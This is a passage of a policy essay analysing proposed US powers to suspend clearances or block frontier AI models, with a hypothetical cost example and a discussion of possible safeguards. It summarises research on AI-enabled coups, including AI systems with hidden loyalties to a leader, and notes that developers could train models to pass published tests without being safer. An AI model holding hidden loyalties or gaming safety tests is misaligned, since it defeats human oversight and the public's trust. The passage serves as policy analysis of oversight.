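Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in Congress, and Politico published it on October 16. Its threshold of harm is about the same, but the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block anything, and no other agency or official could suspend a model. The draft would require evaluators to report an imminent risk within 72 hours, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Evaluators would have to register with the department but would not need a license. The deciding judge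 would sit in Washington, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

Safety advocates disliked the draft. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) points out that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The judge would have to consider how blocking a model might hurt the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the judge would not have to consider the harm of *not* blocking it.

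Hashim attributes the draft to a company "targeted by a capricious executive branch" that wants to protect itself. That seems right, and the motive is understandable after the events of 2026. But a rule that protects Anthropic from unfair orders also protects careless competitors when an order is justified. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft left out some of what the company wants in law (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

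Amodei went further the next month. His proposal, which he calls an early outline, has five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the most advanced development. Under it, the government could block risky training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still rejects a general pause (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Anthropic has already begun working with embedded evaluators, who are meant to have much the same access as employees.

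Evaluators with that much access need to be trustworthy. But if they needed a security clearance, officials could decide who inspects a company by granting or refusing one. The drafters of this part of the law will have to specify what happens if the government revokes an evaluator's clearance during an inspection.

Other proposals focus less on stopping a model. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would set up an evaluation program in the Energy Department, which Hawley called "pretty modest" (Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* (2026)). The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a plan for mandatory CAISI tests that could not block a release. A company could go ahead if the testers missed their deadline, so the strength of the requirement would depend on CAISI's staffing.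 Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune are preparing another bill, which Semafor describes as the only one with a chance of passing before 2027.

### The powers compared

| Power | Who decides, and on what standard | Notice | Court | What a company loses while it waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearances for classified work (in force) | Agency officials, under published guidelines | Reasons and a reply before a final loss, but not before a suspension | None for individual decisions; on appeal for group suspensions | Classified work |
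| "Any lawful use" terms (in force) | The defense secretary, as a buyer | Contract talks | Contract courts; a district court for retaliation | Pentagon sales |
| Section 4713 exclusion (in force) | An agency head who finds that someone might manipulate the product | Beforehand, unless urgent | D.C. Circuit | The agency's contracts and its contractors' work for it |
| Review before release (in force, voluntary) | Federal reviewers, on national security risk | The company chooses to submit | No order to challenge | Up to a month, if it delays the release |
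| Accord auditors (agreed, voluntary) | An auditor the company hires, with minimum standards for controls due in January | Agreed dates | No order to challenge | Nothing in law |
| Clearances for all access to weights (an idea) | Unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled | Possibly all work on the model |
| FRONTIER Act verifiers (proposed) | A licensed verifier, on whether risk controls are adequate | 14 days to respond to a report | Federal court, if an attorney general seeks penalties | Up to $1 million a day if it refuses access |
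| FRONTIER Act suspension (proposed) | The commerce secretary, on imminent catastrophic risk | Beforehand, unless the risk is too close | District court in Washington, after a final order | Use of the model, for up to 45 days before most claims can be heard |
| Anthropic's draft (proposed) | A federal judge, on imminent catastrophic risk | Through the court case | Federal court in Washington | Probably nothing until the judge rules |

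### A Perkins Coie order for an AI company

Suppose Congress required a clearance for all work on a frontier model, including training, testing, running and repairing it. One company has 4,000 staff, of whom 2,500 hold the clearance. It spends $30 million a day on development, mostly on computing it has already committed to pay for, and earns $40 billion a year. (These numbers are invented.) The president dislikes the company's politics and signs an order suspending all 2,500 clearances "pending a review".

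On the first day, the company has to stop its training run or leave it unattended, and it loses $30 million either way. The model its customers use may keep running for a while, but nobody is allowed to fix a fault or block a new kind of misuse, so a cautious company would switch it off. The order also locks out the people who monitor the model for dangerous behavior, so although it was issued in the name of security, it would leave the model less supervised.

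In the first month, the idle spending reaches $900 million and customers sign with competitors. If the order lets people regain their clearances by changing employers, the best engineers have a good reason to leave within weeks. If the suspension follows them, no competitor can use them either, and they may leave the field or the country.

By the end of the first year, the company has wasted about $11 billion, and its competitors have released newer models. If half its customers have left, it has lost up to another $20 billion in revenue. It may then win an injunction, but like Perkins Coie, it could not recover the money.

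Nearly everyone at Perkins Coie could have kept working through a year-long suspension of the firm's clearances. Its serious losses came from clients, and a judge blocked the part of the order affecting them in six days. The AI company's losses would come from the clearance suspension, which judges were slowest to block. WilmerHale waited 61 days for its clearances and Zaid waited nearly ten months. For the AI company, those waits would mean $1.8 billion and $8.9 billion in idle spending, respectively.

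The threat of a suspension might be enough, without the president signing anything. A 5 percent chance of a 61-day suspension would cost the company about $92 million on average, not counting lost customers. The company would have reason to accept any demand that cost less than that, and the public might never hear about it.

The company might do better than this for two reasons. First, the government might need its model. That kind of need protected SpaceX, but officials could exempt the staff who serve the Pentagon and suspend the rest. Second, the company would have a better legal argument than the law firms. *Egan* rests mainly on the president's authority over classified information, while a company's weights are private property and usually not classified. The government would answer with *Foote v. Moniz*, the case about nuclear workers. If a statute required clearances but didn't address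 judicial review, judges would have to choose between these arguments while the company's losses grew.

### The case for strong and fast powers

Model weights are easier to steal than most things a government protects, and they can't be recovered once a foreign intelligence service has a copy. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., RAND, 2024) lists 38 ways of attacking them, several of which depend on someone inside the company. In 2024 federal prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with taking confidential files on the company's AI computing systems while secretly working with companies in China. An employer can check references and monitor its own network, but only government vetting can search intelligence files for an applicant's foreign contacts.

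Some models are also dangerous in themselves. In an essay on AI policy, Amodei writes that Claude Mythos Preview showed that frontier models pose "very real risks to cybersecurity", including to banks and critical infrastructure (Amodei). In September he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since about the summer (Amodei 2026). Rules that take a year to apply may be of little use against a model that a company replaces within months.

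Speed and secrecy matter in both situations. If officials learn from an intercepted message that an employee plans to copy the weights that night, advance notice would warn the thief, and a published explanation could expose the source. If a model can break into hospital networks, a detailed public order might teach others how to do it. The FRONTIER Act lets the secretary redact final orders and doesn't require provisional ones to be published, though Congress must receive copies of both within three days.

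These are good arguments for acting within hours, but much weaker ones for keeping a company out of court for six weeks. Once officials have locked the suspect's account or stopped the release, they have the protection they needed, and a judge can read secret evidence in private. The espionage argument is also mostly about individuals, so it rarely justifies suspending thousands of people at once.

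### The case that they invite political control

The powers that officials used against the law firms, SentinelOne and Anthropic could not stop a company from doing its main work. A future power that could do that would harm a refusing company far more. There are also only about five frontier labs, according to the Institute for Security and Technology, so an administration that could intimidate two or three of them would have influence over much of the technology.

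*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, published by the research organization Forethought, describes where this could lead. People who seize power have always needed help from soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse. The paper argues that advanced AI could do their work instead. It warns about AI systems loyal to one leader, systems with hidden loyalties that are hard to detect, and a small group gaining exclusive access to the best AI.

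If they are right, AI company staff are among the people best placed to spot a hidden loyalty in a model or refuse to build one. A president who could suspend their clearances could remove those who object and keep those who comply. Such systems and conduct may never appear, and the four law firms' victories show that courts still restrain presidents. But a clearance law might last for decades, and the legislators who pass it can't know who will use it.

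The same paper also supports outside oversight, because company executives could try to seize power too. Embedded evaluators would make that harder. But oversight becomes dangerous if the same administration can choose the evaluators, suspend the staff and keep its reasons secret. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out "lawful activity of the Federal Government". A verifier could therefore report a model that criminals might use to attack a city, but might have no duty to report a dangerous use by the government if it was legal.

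The two cases conflict less than they seem to. Officials need to act within hours against a suspected thief or a dangerous release, but the risk of political control comes mainly from suspending whole companies for months without a believable reason.

### Safeguards that would have changed these cases

A rule requiring an individual finding before officials suspend anyone's clearance would have changed the most cases. Trump could not have suspended everyone at the four law firms or SentinelOne in a single sentence, and the agencies that revoked Zaid's access would have needed their own reason. At the company in the example, even a five-hour review of each of the 2,500 people would take 12,500 hours, or a year's work for about six people. The rule would not have protected Anthropic, because Hegseth made a finding about the company. The rule would hurt security if officials knew there was a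 spy on a team but not who it was. Congress could allow for that by letting officials freeze a small group's clearances for a few days.

**Published criteria** would have ruled out the reasons Trump gave for most of the law firm suspensions, since the clearance guidelines do not cover them. But Anthropic lost in Washington under criteria that Congress had published but worded broadly. If the statute had defined "manipulate" as Judge Henderson read it, the company would probably have won. The government already publishes its standards for people. Publishing the exact tests for models would be riskier, because a developer could train a model to pass them without making it safer. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary would have to apply any published methods before making a full finding, but would not have to publish any.

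Notice with reasons might have helped Anthropic most. A week of discussion could have corrected the technical mistake that Lin found in Michael's memo. Perkins Coie would have gained less, because Trump already knew whom the firm had represented and objected to that work. Notice is risky when the target is an insider who could copy files before leaving, but officials can avoid most of that risk by cutting off access first and giving reasons within days. Notice helps only if officials take the reply seriously, though, and Hegseth had already called his decision final when he rejected Anthropic's reply.

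A decision-maker whom the president couldn't fire at will might have protected Zaid, whose access the agencies revoked because Trump told them to. But this safeguard is also the one most likely to fail in court. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Supreme Court struck down similar protection for the head of a consumer finance agency, and *Egan* gives the president a further argument where secrets are involved. Anthropic's draft avoids this problem by having a judge decide. That takes time, and a judge or protected official who misjudges a real threat is hard to overrule. The FRONTIER Act offers no such protection. The president can dismiss the commerce secretary, who would appoint the official in charge of AI security.

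A **ban on retaliation** could give targets a clear right to have a court hear their claim. The First Amendment already forbids retaliation, but the firms and Zaid lacked that right, and the Supreme Court left room in *Egan* for Congress to provide it. Such a statute would have given Judge Leon firmer ground for restoring WilmerHale's clearances in March 2025 and deprived the government of its main argument against Zaid. Federal law already forbids officials to take a clearance in reprisal for whistleblowing, but it sends complaints to agencies and inspectors general rather than courts. To help in a case like Anthropic's, the ban would also need to cover a company that openly refuses a contract term, because the Washington majority treated that refusal as separate from protected advocacy. A disloyal employee who had criticized the president could use a lawsuit to delay removal. To limit that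 risk, courts could leave a suspension in place while they decide, and rule for the government if it proves it would have taken the same action anyway.

Quick court review matters more to an AI company than to a law firm. The example company spends $30 million a day while idle, so a ruling within a week would limit that spending to $210 million. Judges already examine secret evidence in surveillance and criminal cases, so they could do it here. But the company would need a lawyer with a clearance to answer that evidence, and the president could suspend the lawyer's clearance too, as he did at WilmerHale, Anthropic's law firm. A good law would therefore protect the lawyer's clearance until the case ended, unless a judge agreed to remove it. The risk to security is that more people would see the secrets, and a judge working quickly might let a spy back in.

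**Automatic expiry** would have helped SentinelOne by forcing officials to justify its suspension or end it. That suspension may still be in force more than a year and a half after Trump ordered a review. Expiry does little harm to security as long as officials can renew a suspension that is still needed, although an agency might let one lapse by accident. The FRONTIER Act's limits of 45 and 90 days are therefore sensible, but they are too long to be an AI company's only protection. A 45-day suspension would cost the company in the example $1.35 billion, and the secretary could then let it lapse without ever defending it to a judge.
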